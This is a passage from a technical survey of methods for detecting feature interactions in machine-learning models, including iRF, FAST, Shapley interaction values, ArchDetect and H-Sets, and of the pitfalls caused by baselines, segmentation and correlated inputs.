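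A large κ would also keep out real interactions, so Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data. They acknowledge that the device works less well for forms of dependence other than near-linear correlation. It also can't fix the three-leaf tree, because x₁ has only two values and so can't be split a second time. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the device, because it has to be in place during training.

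### Why trees miss exclusive-or

Trees choose one split at a time, which works well for some interactions and badly for others. Consider two features that are 0 or 1 independently and equally often. With logical AND, splitting on x₁ separates rows where the outcome is always 0 from rows where it is 1 half the time, so the tree finds x₁ immediately and x₂ right after. With exclusive-or (XOR), the outcome is 1 in half the rows on each side of a split on x₁, exactly as before the split. The improvement is zero. A second split on x₂ would then predict every outcome perfectly, but the tree has no reason to make the first one, and any irrelevant feature with a slight chance association will beat it. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) illustrate this in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*

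Random forests partly avoid the problem because they consider only a random subset of features at each split. A forest sometimes splits on x₁ because the other candidates are no better. This becomes rare as the number of irrelevant features grows, and genetics studies show the consequences. *Screening large-scale association study data* (Lunetta, Hayward et al., 2004) reported that, in data with hundreds to thousands of genetic variants, forests ranked disease-related variants higher than one-at-a-time tests did when variants interacted. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (Winham, Colby et al., 2012) found that this advantage disappears as the number of variants increases, until forests effectively identify only variants that also have an effect on their own.

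No detector can recover an interaction that the model never learned. A low score for a pair of features in a forest may therefore mean either that the data contain no interaction between them or that greedy splitting missed one.

### Whether importance measures can identify interactions

Wright and colleagues distinguish between capturing an interaction, which means ranking the features involved as important, and detecting it, which means identifying it as an interaction. They argue that papers often claim to detect interactions when their evidence shows only that they capture them. Loose language contributes to this. In *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2015) complain that many authors writing about random forests leave "interaction" undefined or use it inconsistently.

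To test both abilities, Wright and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants. Two variants formed the pair of interest, five others had main effects only, and 93 were irrelevant. The researchers gave the pair an interaction only, main effects only, or one of three mixtures of the two. They also varied the effect sizes, how common the variants were, and how many features the forest considered at each split. For each setting, they trained forests of 500 trees on 100 data sets.

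One study compared three importance measures for pairs of features. The first shuffles the values of both features and records how much accuracy the forest loses. The second measures how soon a split on one feature follows a split on the other. The third replaces the splits below each feature's first appearance with random choices. It then compares the accuracy lost from doing this for both features together with the sum of the losses from doing it for each alone.

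With moderate effects and equally common variants, all three measures ranked the pair higher when it had only main effects than when it had only an interaction. The first measure does this by definition, because shuffling two individually important features hurts accuracy whether or not they interact. The second also favors pairs of important features, because they tend to be near the root and therefore near each other. The third subtracts the individual effects, and it did best overall. When the interaction was stronger, the third measure usually ranked the pair high if there was only an interaction and low if there were only main effects. But none of the measures found the pair reliably when the other five variants had strong main effects. The test was also easier than a real search, because Wright and colleagues left all pairs with irrelevant variants out of the ranking.

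Forests did much better at capturing interactions. In the moderate setting, both interacting variants ranked in the top seven almost every time on an importance measure based on how much a feature's splits improve the separation of the classes. However, the "interaction only" model included an average effect of a single variant, unlike a pure interaction such as XOR. In one version of the model, the risk of disease is 35% for people without the first variant, whatever their second variant, and rises with the second variant for people who carry the first. Averaged over the second variant, the risks are about 35%, 42% and 50% for people with zero, one and two copies of the first. A tree can find that difference with a single split, so we can learn little from these results about interactions with no average effect.

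### Iterative random forests

Most of these measures score pairs one at a time, which is impractical for larger sets. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, search the paths directly for sets of any size. Their method, iRF, works as follows for an outcome with two classes:

1. Train a random forest and compute the importance of each feature.
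2. Train another forest in which the chance of considering a feature at a split is proportional to its importance in the previous forest. Repeat this several times.
3. Draw new samples of the data with replacement, and train a forest with the final weights on each.
4. In each of these forests, list the features on the path of every row in every tree, and keep the paths that predict the class of interest.
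5. Pick a path at random, keep only the features it shares with a second random path, then with a third, and so on. Record the features that remain, and repeat many times.
6. Give each recorded set a stability score, which is the share of the samples from step 3 in which it survived.

Step 5, the random intersection trees of Shah and Meinshausen, avoids testing every possible set by keeping only the features that randomly chosen paths share. A set of features found on 70% of the paths has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being on all of five random paths, while a set found on 20% of the paths has a 0.03% chance. Frequent sets therefore appear quickly over hundreds of repetitions, regardless of their size.

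The reweighting in step 2 was essential. In one simulation with 50 features, Basu and colleagues set the outcome by an AND, OR or XOR rule on four of them, then flipped 20% of the outcomes. An ordinary forest never recovered the full set of four. After four or five rounds of reweighting, and with enough data, the full set was always the most stable set of its size. Features with a clear effect move towards the root as their weights grow, and the remaining features then become useful within the branches.

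The XOR result is less impressive than it sounds because each feature also had an effect of its own. The rule gave class 1 if an odd number of the four features exceeded 1. Each feature exceeded 1 only a quarter of the time, so before the flipping, the chance of class 1 was 56% when a given feature was above the threshold and 44% when it was below. Basu and colleagues say they chose the threshold to make some of the features individually useful, and they expect iRF to do worse without such features when there are many more features than rows.

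The iRF paper also reports cases where the method does poorly. When one rule generated most of the outcomes and a second rule the rest, iRF found only the first, because its feature weights are global and shift towards the features of the dominant rule. When features came in blocks of ten with a correlation of 0.75, iRF needed five rounds to recover an eight-feature XOR rule and also returned many more false sets.

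### Fly enhancers and human splicing

Basu and colleagues applied iRF to enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on, in fruit fly embryos. The data covered 7,809 DNA sequences, about 10% of them active, with measurements of the proteins bound to each. Among transcription factors, the proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, iRF found 20 pairs with stability scores above 0.5. Earlier research had reported a relationship for 16 of them.

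This figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A pair counted as previously reported if one factor regulates the other, or if researchers had linked joint binding to higher gene expression. But one factor can regulate another without their effects on enhancers being non-additive. The figure also isn't compared with the share of reported relationships among other pairs of these much-studied factors. All 20 pairs come from just eight factors, which can form only 28 pairs. Repeatedly increasing the weights of a few individually important features could produce a list like this even if there were no interactions.

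The evidence is much better for one set of three factors, Zelda, Giant and Krüppel (stability score 0.7), because Basu and colleagues plotted the outcome itself on held-out data. Among sequences with little Krüppel, fewer than 10% were active, regardless of the amounts of Zelda and Giant. Among sequences with more Krüppel, the active share rose to 60% when Zelda and Giant were both abundant. Since Zelda and Giant made a difference only in the second group, no change of output scale could remove the interaction. After five rounds, iRF found nine sets of three with a stability score above 0.5, compared with none without reweighting.

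The second application predicted which segments of a gene, called exons, human cells keep when they splice its transcript. With 23,823 exons and 270 features, iRF found a set of six features with a stability score of 0.5, and two of its five-feature subsets scored 1.0. There are more than 100 billion possible sets of six, too many to test individually, but the analysis took only 27 minutes on 24 processor cores. Many exons with high levels of all six features had high splicing rates, which suggests an AND rule. But six separate effects that add up could also produce this pattern, and Basu and colleagues don't compare the two explanations.

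iRF doesn't distinguish additive from non-additive effects. Two features with strong main effects and no interaction will share paths in every sample, and can therefore get a stability score of 1.0. This may partly explain why iRF placed only 44% of the true pairs in its top 15 in Gao and Sun's tests. A stability score measures how reliably features appear together on paths, so high-scoring sets are candidates for a test of additivity, such as the H-statistic or a plot of the joint-effect surface.

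### Adding directions to the paths

Ordinary iRF ignores the direction a path takes at each split, so it treats "high Zelda and high Giant" as the same set as "high Zelda and low Giant". *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) records the direction as a sign. A set of s features then has 2ˢ signed combinations instead of one, but the search still takes the same order of computation. In simulations, the signed version recovered interactions better. Its interactions are easier to interpret because each describes a specific region of the data.

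Signs also made it possible to prove when the paths reveal the true interactions. In *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, Behr and colleagues (2021) assume that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of AND rules, each of which requires certain features to be above or below a threshold. They then calculate the probability of meeting a given signed set on a walk down a tree from the root, turning left or right at random at each node and counting only splits that improve the fit by more than a minimum amount. For a set of size s, this probability is at most 2⁻ˢ.

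If a single rule applies when x₁ and x₂ are both low, a tree that starts with x₁ needs to split on x₂ only in the low-x₁ branch, and a tree that starts with x₂ needs to split on x₁ only in the low-x₂ branch. If half the trees start with each feature, the probabilities are as follows.

| Signed set | Trees starting with x₁ | Trees starting with x₂ | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
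| x₂ low | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| x₁ low, x₂ low | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ low, x₂ high | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Only the true rule reaches its maximum. Behr and colleagues prove that a procedure based on this property recovers the signed interactions with probability approaching 1 as the amount of data grows.

The same calculation shows that the paths can distinguish an interaction from two main effects only if we compare the pair with each feature alone. If x₁ and x₂ have separate effects, every tree splits on both features in all branches, and "x₁ low, x₂ low" again reaches its maximum of 1/4. But each feature then also reaches its own maximum of 1/2, whereas with the AND rule each stays below 1/2.

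The guarantee applies to outcomes that change abruptly at thresholds. This is plausible for proteins that must reach a certain concentration to have an effect, but less so for outcomes such as insurance claims, which change gradually with age.

### Ranking pairs by their residuals with FAST

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, skip the paths and use very small trees to search for pairs that an additive model fails to explain. Their method, FAST, has four steps:

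1. Fit an additive model, with one curve per feature, and compute its residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the predictions.
2. For a pair of features, choose one cut point on each. The two cuts divide the data into four regions.
3. Predict the mean residual in each region, and calculate how much this reduces the squared error. If region q contains n_q rows whose residuals sum to S_q, the reduction is Σ S_q²/n_q.
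4. Repeat for all combinations of cut points. The largest reduction is the score of the pair.

In the small table with one changed cell, the first two rows have the same residuals. Cutting x₁ between 2 and 3 keeps these rows together, so the four regions match the residuals exactly, and the reduction per cell equals the whole interaction energy, 89.

FAST is quick because it groups each feature's values into bins and stores running totals of the residuals, so it can look up the sums for the four regions made by any pair of cuts without going through the rows again. It can also easily detect an XOR interaction between two features, because it makes both cuts together and the first doesn't have to be useful by itself. It would detect an interaction that changes sign many times, like the squares of a chessboard, poorly because positive and negative residuals would mostly cancel within each region.

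FAST finds interactions in the data, not in a trained model. Someone examining a model can replace the outcomes with the model's predictions, which also removes the noise in the outcomes. The score then measures how far the model is from its best additive approximation.

FAST's main weakness is that the four-region model can represent main effects as well as interactions. If the additive model hasn't fully captured a feature's curved main effect, any pair that includes the feature can reduce the error by fitting what is left. Gao and Sun observed this on artificial data with 50 features and three interacting pairs. They used accuracy on held-out data to choose how many of FAST's top pairs to keep, up to 20, and kept 20 in every run. These always included the three true pairs, but the other 17 were false. Of the false pairs, 83% contained one feature with a main effect. Fitting the additive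 model more closely before step 2 should reduce the problem, as should removing the main effects of each region model before scoring it.

### Shapley interaction values

FAST gives each pair of features a single score for the whole data set. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, instead calculate each pair's contribution to each prediction. They build on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's payoff among its members according to what each adds to the possible smaller teams. Here the payoff is the prediction, and the members are the features.

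For one row of data, let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The interaction value of x₁ and x₂ in a model with p features is

Φ₁₂ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {1,2}) − v(S ∪ {1}) − v(S ∪ {2}) + v(S)]

with weights w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 2)! / (2(p − 1)!).

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracketed term measures how much the effect of learning x₁ changes when x₂ is already known. The weights add up to one half because the pair's contribution is split equally between Φ₁₂ and Φ₂₁.

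In the changed cell of the small table, the prediction is 130. The expected prediction is the row mean, 100, if only x₁ is known, the column mean, 120, if only x₂ is known, and the overall mean, 103.3, if neither is known. The pair's contribution is therefore 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.3 = 13.3, the same as the residual in that cell. Pairs are usually ranked by the average absolute value of their contributions over all rows of the data set. Here that average is 8.9, close to the 9.4 from the square root of the interaction energy.

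With 30 features, the sum for a single pair has 268 million terms. Lundberg and colleagues avoid computing every term by using the structure of the trees, since only the features on a path affect whether a row reaches its leaf. Their algorithm gives exact values in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, leaves and features and the square of the depth. Two features that never share a path get a value of exactly zero. In Gao and Sun's tests on boosted trees, this score ranked pairs about as well as the interaction energy did.

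Shapley values also detect some interactions that disappear from the joint-effect surface. In the earlier model x₁x₂x₃, whose pairwise surfaces are all flat, the bracket for x₁ and x₂ equals x₁x₂x₃ when x₃ is known, so the pair receives half of the prediction. The three pairs together receive one and a half times the prediction, so each feature gets a "main effect" of minus one sixth of the prediction to make the total correct. The model has no such main effects, so the values for single features need careful interpretation when there are higher-order interactions.

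Correlated features cause a more serious error, which depends on how the software calculates v(S). The version that relies only on the trees follows both branches at a split on an unknown feature and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Suppose a four-leaf tree computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ exactly, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in 90% of the rows. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the pair's calculated contribution is −0.8b·x₁, although the function is additive. If it splits on x₂ first, the contribution is −0.8a·x₂, although the predictions are the same. Filling in the unknown features from a set of background rows, independently of the known ones, gives the correct answer of zero in both cases, but some of the resulting inputs are unrealistic, as with partial dependence.

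## Testing for interactions at a single prediction by changing the input

A Shapley interaction value averages over every possible set of known features, but four predictions are enough to check whether two features interact in one context, with the other features held fixed. The test uses only the model's predictions, so it also works on text and image classifiers, whose possible inputs can't be laid out on a grid.

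### Four predictions

The test compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For text, the baseline might be a blank token in place of each word. Take two features and compute the prediction with both at their actual values, with only one of them (the other set to its baseline value), with only the other, and with neither. Then calculate

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

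Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The film was not bad". The scores below are invented log-odds, where positive values indicate a favourable review.

| | "bad" blanked out | "bad" present |
|---|---|---|
| "not" blanked out | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| "not" present | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The result is 1.1 + 0.4 + 2.5 + 0.2 = 4.2. Adding "not" raises the score by 3.6 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.6 when "bad" is missing, so the two effects differ by 4.2.

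If the words had only separate effects, the result would be zero. The result has no sampling error, so any nonzero value proves that the model contains an interaction. A zero doesn't rule one out, because the words could still interact in another sentence or against another baseline.

### ArchDetect

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, turn this test into a detector called ArchDetect. It scores a pair in one context as

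ω = [(f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)) / (h₁h₂)]²

where h₁ and h₂ are the distances between the two features' actual and baseline values. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set both distances to 1. For a classifier, f is the score of one class before the conversion to a probability.

ArchDetect averages ω over only two contexts. In one, all the other features keep their values from the input, and in the other they all take their baseline values. For "not" and "bad", the baseline context is the two words surrounded by blanks. If the difference there were 3.2, the pair's score would be the average of 4.2² and 3.2², or 13.9. A thorough search would average ω over every combination of the other features being present or absent, which for 40 features means 275 billion contexts for each pair.

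Squaring before averaging prevents opposite effects from cancelling. In the model x₁x₂x₃, with an input of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s, the difference for x₁ and x₂ is 4 when x₃ is 1 and −4 when x₃ is −1. Each feature's input and baseline values are 2 apart, so dividing the difference by 2 × 2 and squaring gives a score of 1 in both contexts. ArchDetect therefore detects this interaction, which does not appear on the joint-effect surface.

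The number of predictions grows with the square of the number of features. Many pairs share the same altered inputs, so p features need p² + p + 2 predictions in total. That is 422 for a 20-word sentence and about a million for a 1,000-word document. A million predictions is a serious obstacle if each one comes from a large language model.

### Merging pairs into larger sets

ArchDetect builds larger sets by merging pairs that overlap. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "very", the three words become one set. A higher-order interaction implies an interaction between every two of its members, so merging the pairs should recover the whole set. But overlapping pairs don't always form a higher-order interaction. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, merging gives {1, 2, 3}, although x₁ and x₃ don't interact. Tsang and colleagues accept this because sets that don't overlap are easier to display and make it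 possible to divide the prediction among them.

Merging also needs a cutoff, because nearly every pair of features in a trained model interacts slightly, and joining all the pairs would put every feature in one set. In their illustrations, Tsang and colleagues keep the top three pairs for text and the top five for images. This limits the size of the sets. Three pairs can link at most four words, so an interaction among six words could not appear as one set.

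The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), a summary of the referees' comments, included a request to discuss how to choose the cutoff. The published paper instead offers a slider that lets users watch the sets change. In one film review, "predictable" and "but" count against the film at first. When the user moves the slider to include more pairs, the two words join a set with "jumps with style", and their contribution becomes positive. Whether a word appears as criticism or praise can therefore depend on the cutoff, which has no agreed value.

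### An interaction that both contexts miss

Using two contexts is safe only if, as Tsang and colleagues explicitly assume, no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of input values and baseline values. This assumption is often reasonable for text, because a blank token shouldn't combine with "terrible" and "horrible" to produce a special effect.

A NeurIPS referee gave a case where the assumption fails. Suppose part of a model returns 1 if exactly five of ten features are positive, the input has all ten positive, and the baseline has none. ArchDetect changes two features at a time, so it only tries inputs with zero to two or eight to ten positive features. This part of the model never returns 1 on those inputs, so every pair of features within it scores zero.

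Six features are enough to produce the same failure. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and consider

x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄)(1 − x₅)(1 − x₆)

This term is nonzero only if three particular features are present and the other three are absent. At most two features are absent in the input context, and at most two are present in the baseline context, so all 15 pairs score zero. The test can still detect terms with a less even mix of present and absent features. For x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), it detects interactions between x₄ and each of the other three features, and merging these pairs recovers the full set.

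Missing the six-feature term does little harm when explaining this one prediction, because the term is zero at both the input and the baseline and so contributes nothing to the difference between the predictions at those two points. But a list of the model's interactions would be incomplete without it.

Tsang and colleagues tested the assumption by adding randomly mixed contexts one at a time and checking how many of the top five or ten pairs stayed the same. They used BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, and ResNet152, an image classifier. Adding the baseline context to the input context changed the top pairs a lot. Adding a third, random context changed them much less, and the list soon became stable. This gives some support for stopping at two contexts, but each new context also has less weight in the average than the one before, so the list would tend to stabilise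 even if the contexts disagreed.

### Scoring a set's contribution

Knowing that two words interact isn't enough to tell whether together they raise or lower the prediction. Suppose "bad" alone scores −2.0, "awful" alone −2.4, both together −2.9, and neither 0 (again invented numbers). The four-prediction test gives −2.9 + 2.0 + 2.4 + 0 = 1.5. The result is positive because each word lowers the score less when the other is already present, but the two together still lower it by 2.9.

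Archipelago, the framework that contains ArchDetect, therefore scores contributions separately with a formula called ArchAttribute. It puts the set into the baseline and measures the change:

φ = f(set present, everything else at baseline) − f(baseline)

Here φ is −2.9. It includes the main effects of the two words, so a large φ is not evidence of an interaction. If the detected sets don't interact with one another, their contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline.

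One could instead remove the set from the full input and measure how much the prediction falls. An appendix to an early version of Tsang and colleagues' paper shows that this measurement satisfies the same sum rule. The two measurements must agree if the set doesn't interact with the rest of the input. The difference between them is the result of the four-prediction test, with the set treated as one feature and everything else as the other. Computing both is a quick way to check whether the sets on a chart are as separate as they look.

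### Experiments on formulas, text and images

To test detection, Tsang and colleagues wrote four functions of 40 features, with an input of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s. One function contains products of pairs of features. The other three contain logical rules that hold only if every feature in a group has a specified value. The table shows the AUC for ranking pairs, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

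| Method | Products | Two rules on input values | One rule on baseline values, one on input values | One rule on mixed values, one on input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

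The perfect scores show that starting from the actual input helps to find rules that hold there, but they don't show how ArchDetect would rank the interactions of an ordinary model. Most of the rules involve 20 features, and only about one in a million combinations of those features satisfies such a rule, so a method that samples combinations at random will almost never find one that does. ArchDetect instead starts from the two inputs at which the rules hold and changes two features at a time. Tsang and colleagues say that they chose functions suited to these contexts. The mixed rule has only three features, which keeps it within the assumption.

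The tests on real models evaluate ArchAttribute, not ArchDetect. For BERT, Tsang and colleagues compared the scores of phrases with people's sentiment labels for the same phrases. Among the highest and lowest 10% of scores, the correlation was 0.84, against 0.79 for the best competing method and 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index. Removing each phrase from the full sentence, instead of adding it to a blank input, gave a correlation of 0.64, so the phrases clearly interacted with the rest of the sentence. For ResNet152, they tested whether the scores of image regions identified those showing the predicted object. ArchAttribute had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.79 for integrated gradients, a widely used method that scores single features.

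The low figure for the Shapley–Taylor index is unsurprising, since the index measures non-additivity and the labels measure sentiment. Another referee pointed out a deeper problem with the comparison to human labels. A model may reach its prediction for reasons that people wouldn't give, and an accurate explanation of it would then differ from the labels.

The correct answers weren't known in two applications. On chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled as showing COVID-19, the sets clustered around the large blood vessels near the heart. The paper doesn't establish whether that region shows a sign of the disease or a quirk of the images. On online advertising data, Archipelago reported a positive interaction between a user's device and the position of a banner, which means only that the effect of position on the prediction depends on the device. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the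 model chooses the position according to the device, but a model that predicts clicks takes the position as an input rather than choosing it.

### Fitting a small network to altered inputs

Two years earlier, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I trust you more?*, had taken a less direct route. Their method, MAHE, extends LIME, a popular technique that fits a linear model to a black box's predictions on altered copies of one input. A linear model has no interactions, so MAHE fits a small neural network instead:

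1. Make many altered copies of the input. For text, this means blanking out random sets of words.
2. Ask the model for a prediction on each copy, and give more weight to copies that are close to the original.
3. Train a small network to reproduce these predictions.
4. Use NID to rank the interactions from the small network's weights.
5. Fit an additive model to the same predictions, then add the top interactions one by one, recording how much each improves the fit.

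This method samples many mixed contexts, not just the two that ArchDetect uses. It also alters each feature independently, which removes the correlations that make interactions hard to locate in real data. But each step adds error. The small network may fit the predictions badly, particularly when there are more features than copies, and NID can misidentify interactions even in a network that fits well. The user also has to decide how far the copies may differ from the original. Tsang and colleagues warn that too wide a range produces interactions among so many features that they explain nothing, and recommend tuning the range for each task.

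The same research group then applied interaction detection to recommendation systems in *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Their method, GLIDER, searches a black-box recommender for interactions that hold globally and then builds them explicitly into a model. They report that this can improve the model's predictions, which is good evidence that at least some of the interactions were useful. Others could still be false, because including a false interaction may do little harm. They name false positives from unrealistic altered inputs as a problem for future work.

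### How the choice of baseline changes the result

The small table with one changed cell shows how much the test result can depend on the baseline. Let the input be x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where the prediction is 110. With a baseline of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the test gives 110 − 90 − 120 + 100 = 0, so there appears to be no interaction. With a baseline of x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, it gives 110 − 90 − 130 + 70 = −40. Both results are correct, but one compares the middle row with the first and the other compares it with the last.

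For text, the blank token is an obvious baseline, but tabular data usually has no equivalent. An age of zero doesn't mean "age absent", and the average age may be close to the person's own, in which case replacing it changes almost nothing. Images have a similar difficulty. Tsang and colleagues used an all-zero (black) image, and a referee asked whether a white baseline would lead to the same interactions. It probably wouldn't, because with a black baseline, replacing a black region leaves the image unchanged, so the test could never detect an interaction involving a black cat's fur.

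Altered inputs can also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Nobody writes "The film was not _", so a classifier may score it oddly, and the four-prediction test can't distinguish that odd score from an interaction between "not" and "bad". Correlated features cause the same difficulty in partial dependence. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with several baselines, such as a blank, a deletion and a neutral word, and report only the pairs that interact under all of them. For tabular data, real rows from a relevant comparison group make good baselines. For example, a refused applicant could be compared with several accepted ones.

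### How segmentation changes the result

A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and testing every pair would take 2.5 billion predictions. Tsang and colleagues therefore divide the image into regions of similar colour with a program called Quickshift and treat each region as one feature. With 50 regions, ArchDetect needs 2,552 predictions.

The test can only find interactions between regions, because any interaction between pixels in the same region counts as part of that region's main effect. If a dog's eyes and nose fall within one region, the test misses the interaction between them. In text, the units can be too small, because BERT splits uncommon words into pieces. In one review, it divided "lousy" in two and separated "un" from "watchable", and ArchDetect found an interaction between "lousy" and "un". An interaction between pieces of the same word may only reflect spelling, so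 it makes sense to join the pieces before testing.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) groups individual pixels into sets, guided by regions from a separate program, Segment Anything. The method starts from the pixel that integrated gradients rates most important in a region. It adds every pixel whose mixed second derivative with the starting pixel is above a threshold, then repeats the step from the pixels it has added, up to 2,000 or 3,000 in a set. To obtain second derivatives, the method replaces the classifiers' ReLU units with a smooth approximation.

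A comparison of the method with Archipelago used 1,000 correctly classified images from the general ImageNet collection and 1,000 from a set of bird photographs. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measures how far the model's performance falls. A larger fall means that the scores identified pixels the model relied on.

| Classifier | ImageNet: Archipelago | ImageNet: H-Sets | Birds: Archipelago | Birds: H-Sets |
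|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| MobileNet | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

H-Sets did better in every case but took 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with 6 to 14 for Archipelago. Segmentation mattered most on the bird photographs. With DenseNet, the value fell from 0.65 to 0.58 when Quickshift supplied the regions and to 0.56 without any regions. With MobileNet, it rose from 0.60 to 0.62 with both changes.

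None of this shows that H-Sets detects interactions more accurately. DeepLift, which scores each pixel separately and ignores interactions, beat it on two of the four ImageNet classifiers, scoring 0.43 to 0.34 on VGG and 0.43 to 0.38 on DenseNet. H-Sets' score for MobileNet on ImageNet stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as Mehrotra and colleagues varied the interaction threshold from 0.1 to 0.8, but fell to 0.32 when the search started from random pixels. They take the stable scores as a sign that the method is robust. Another reading is that the score is higher when the search starts from important pixels and depends very little on which pixels interact. The threshold also admits only positive derivatives, so the method would miss two image parts that each make the other less necessary, as "bad" and "awful" do in a review.

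### From single predictions to claims about the model

Two features may interact in one input but not in another, so claims about the whole model require tests on many inputs. The simplest approach is to run the detector on each input and count how often each pair is among the strongest. This count discards the size and direction of the interactions, and it favours pairs that interact weakly on every input over pairs that interact strongly on only a few.

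MAHE applies a stricter rule, under which an interaction is context-free if its contribution generally has the same sign wherever it occurs. "Not" and "bad" probably qualify, because together they nearly always contribute positive sentiment, even in a review that is negative overall. Tsang and colleagues check the sign on a range of dissimilar inputs, then alter the model to reverse the interaction at one input and see whether it reverses at the others too. If it does, the consistent sign is unlikely to be a coincidence. They describe the result as evidence rather than proof, since no one can test every input.

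For tabular data, averaging the squared differences keeps the size of the interactions. Each repetition uses one random row as the input and another as the baseline, applies the four-prediction test, and squares the result. In a model with two independent features, the average is exactly four times the interaction energy, so for the small table it is 356, and the energy is 89. With more features, holding the others at the input row's values also preserves interactions that would cancel on the joint-effect surface. In x₁x₂x₃, with each feature equally often −1 or 1, the average is 4 for every pair, although the energy is zero.

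Averages still understate rare interactions, such as the earlier 20-point penalty for the one applicant in 400 who has both traits. With "trait absent" as the baseline, the four-prediction test gives the full 20 points for that applicant and zero for the other 399, so a list based on counts would almost certainly omit the pair.

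## False interactions caused by correlated inputs

The detectors described so far mostly change one or two features and keep the rest of the row. If the features are correlated, many of the altered rows are combinations that never occur, and the model's predictions for them may show an interaction that isn't in the data. A better detector can help with this problem, but not when correlation has put a false interaction into the model itself. This can happen when the model represents part of a true interaction using a feature correlated with one of the interacting features, or when it uses the product of two correlated features to fit a curved effect of one of them.

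### Predictions where there are no data

Suppose the binary inputs x₁ and x₃ are always equal, and the outcome is 0 when both are 0 and 2 when both are 1. Four simple models fit these data perfectly.

| x₁ | x₃ | In the data? | x₁ + x₃ | 2x₁ | 2 if both are 1 | 2 if either is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
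| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The four-prediction test gives 0 for the first two models, 2 for the third and −2 for the last. The models differ only on combinations missing from the data, so they fit the data equally well, and the learning algorithm's built-in biases determine which one training produces. Partial dependence still weights all four combinations equally, so half of the joint-effect surface is extrapolation to combinations outside the data.

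This matters even when the features aren't identical. In 20,000 rows with two independent, normally distributed features, about 500 rows have the first feature more than one standard deviation above its mean and the second more than one below its mean. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected number of such rows is less than 0.1.

Inglis and colleagues created this situation in the simulation mentioned earlier, where x₄ and x₅ falsely appeared to interact. They replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, which has a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄. All the data then lie in a diagonal band that covers 30% of the square of possible values. The true formula is additive in the two features, but the random forest's surface was not. They attribute the false interaction to biased partial dependence curves, a known problem with correlated features. The heatmap can't show how much of the false interaction lies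 outside the band. The forest may also be slightly non-additive inside the band, because it approximates two slopes with steps.

Inglis and colleagues suspect the same problem in a random forest that predicts how many new students enrol at each of 777 American colleges. The highest interaction scores were for the three pairs formed by applications received, applicants accepted and full-time undergraduates. These features are highly correlated, and all three largely measure the size of the college. The surfaces looked linear where there were data, so Inglis and colleagues concluded that the interactions were probably spurious. A nearest-neighbour model also gave high scores to these pairs, so agreement between two kinds of model does not rule out this error.

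Accuracy on held-out rows doesn't reveal false interactions either, because those rows have the same gaps as the training data. Herbinger and colleagues trained a network on 500 rows in which x₁ equalled x₃ plus a little noise. The network explained 92% of the variance in 10,000 new rows, yet its ICE curves for x₁ extended far into regions without data, such as low x₁ with high x₃.

Researchers have discussed extrapolation most in connection with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou state their conclusion in the title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that extrapolation errors affect every non-trivial measure of feature importance. Both papers are about single features,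 but the argument also applies to partial dependence. Shuffling n rows creates n new combinations of one row's value with another row's remaining features, and the H-statistic averages over all n² possible combinations.

### Proxy pairs

Now suppose the outcome is x₁x₂ plus noise, and x₃ is a copy of x₁ with a correlation of 0.9. A model could learn

⅞x₁x₂ + ⅛x₃x₂

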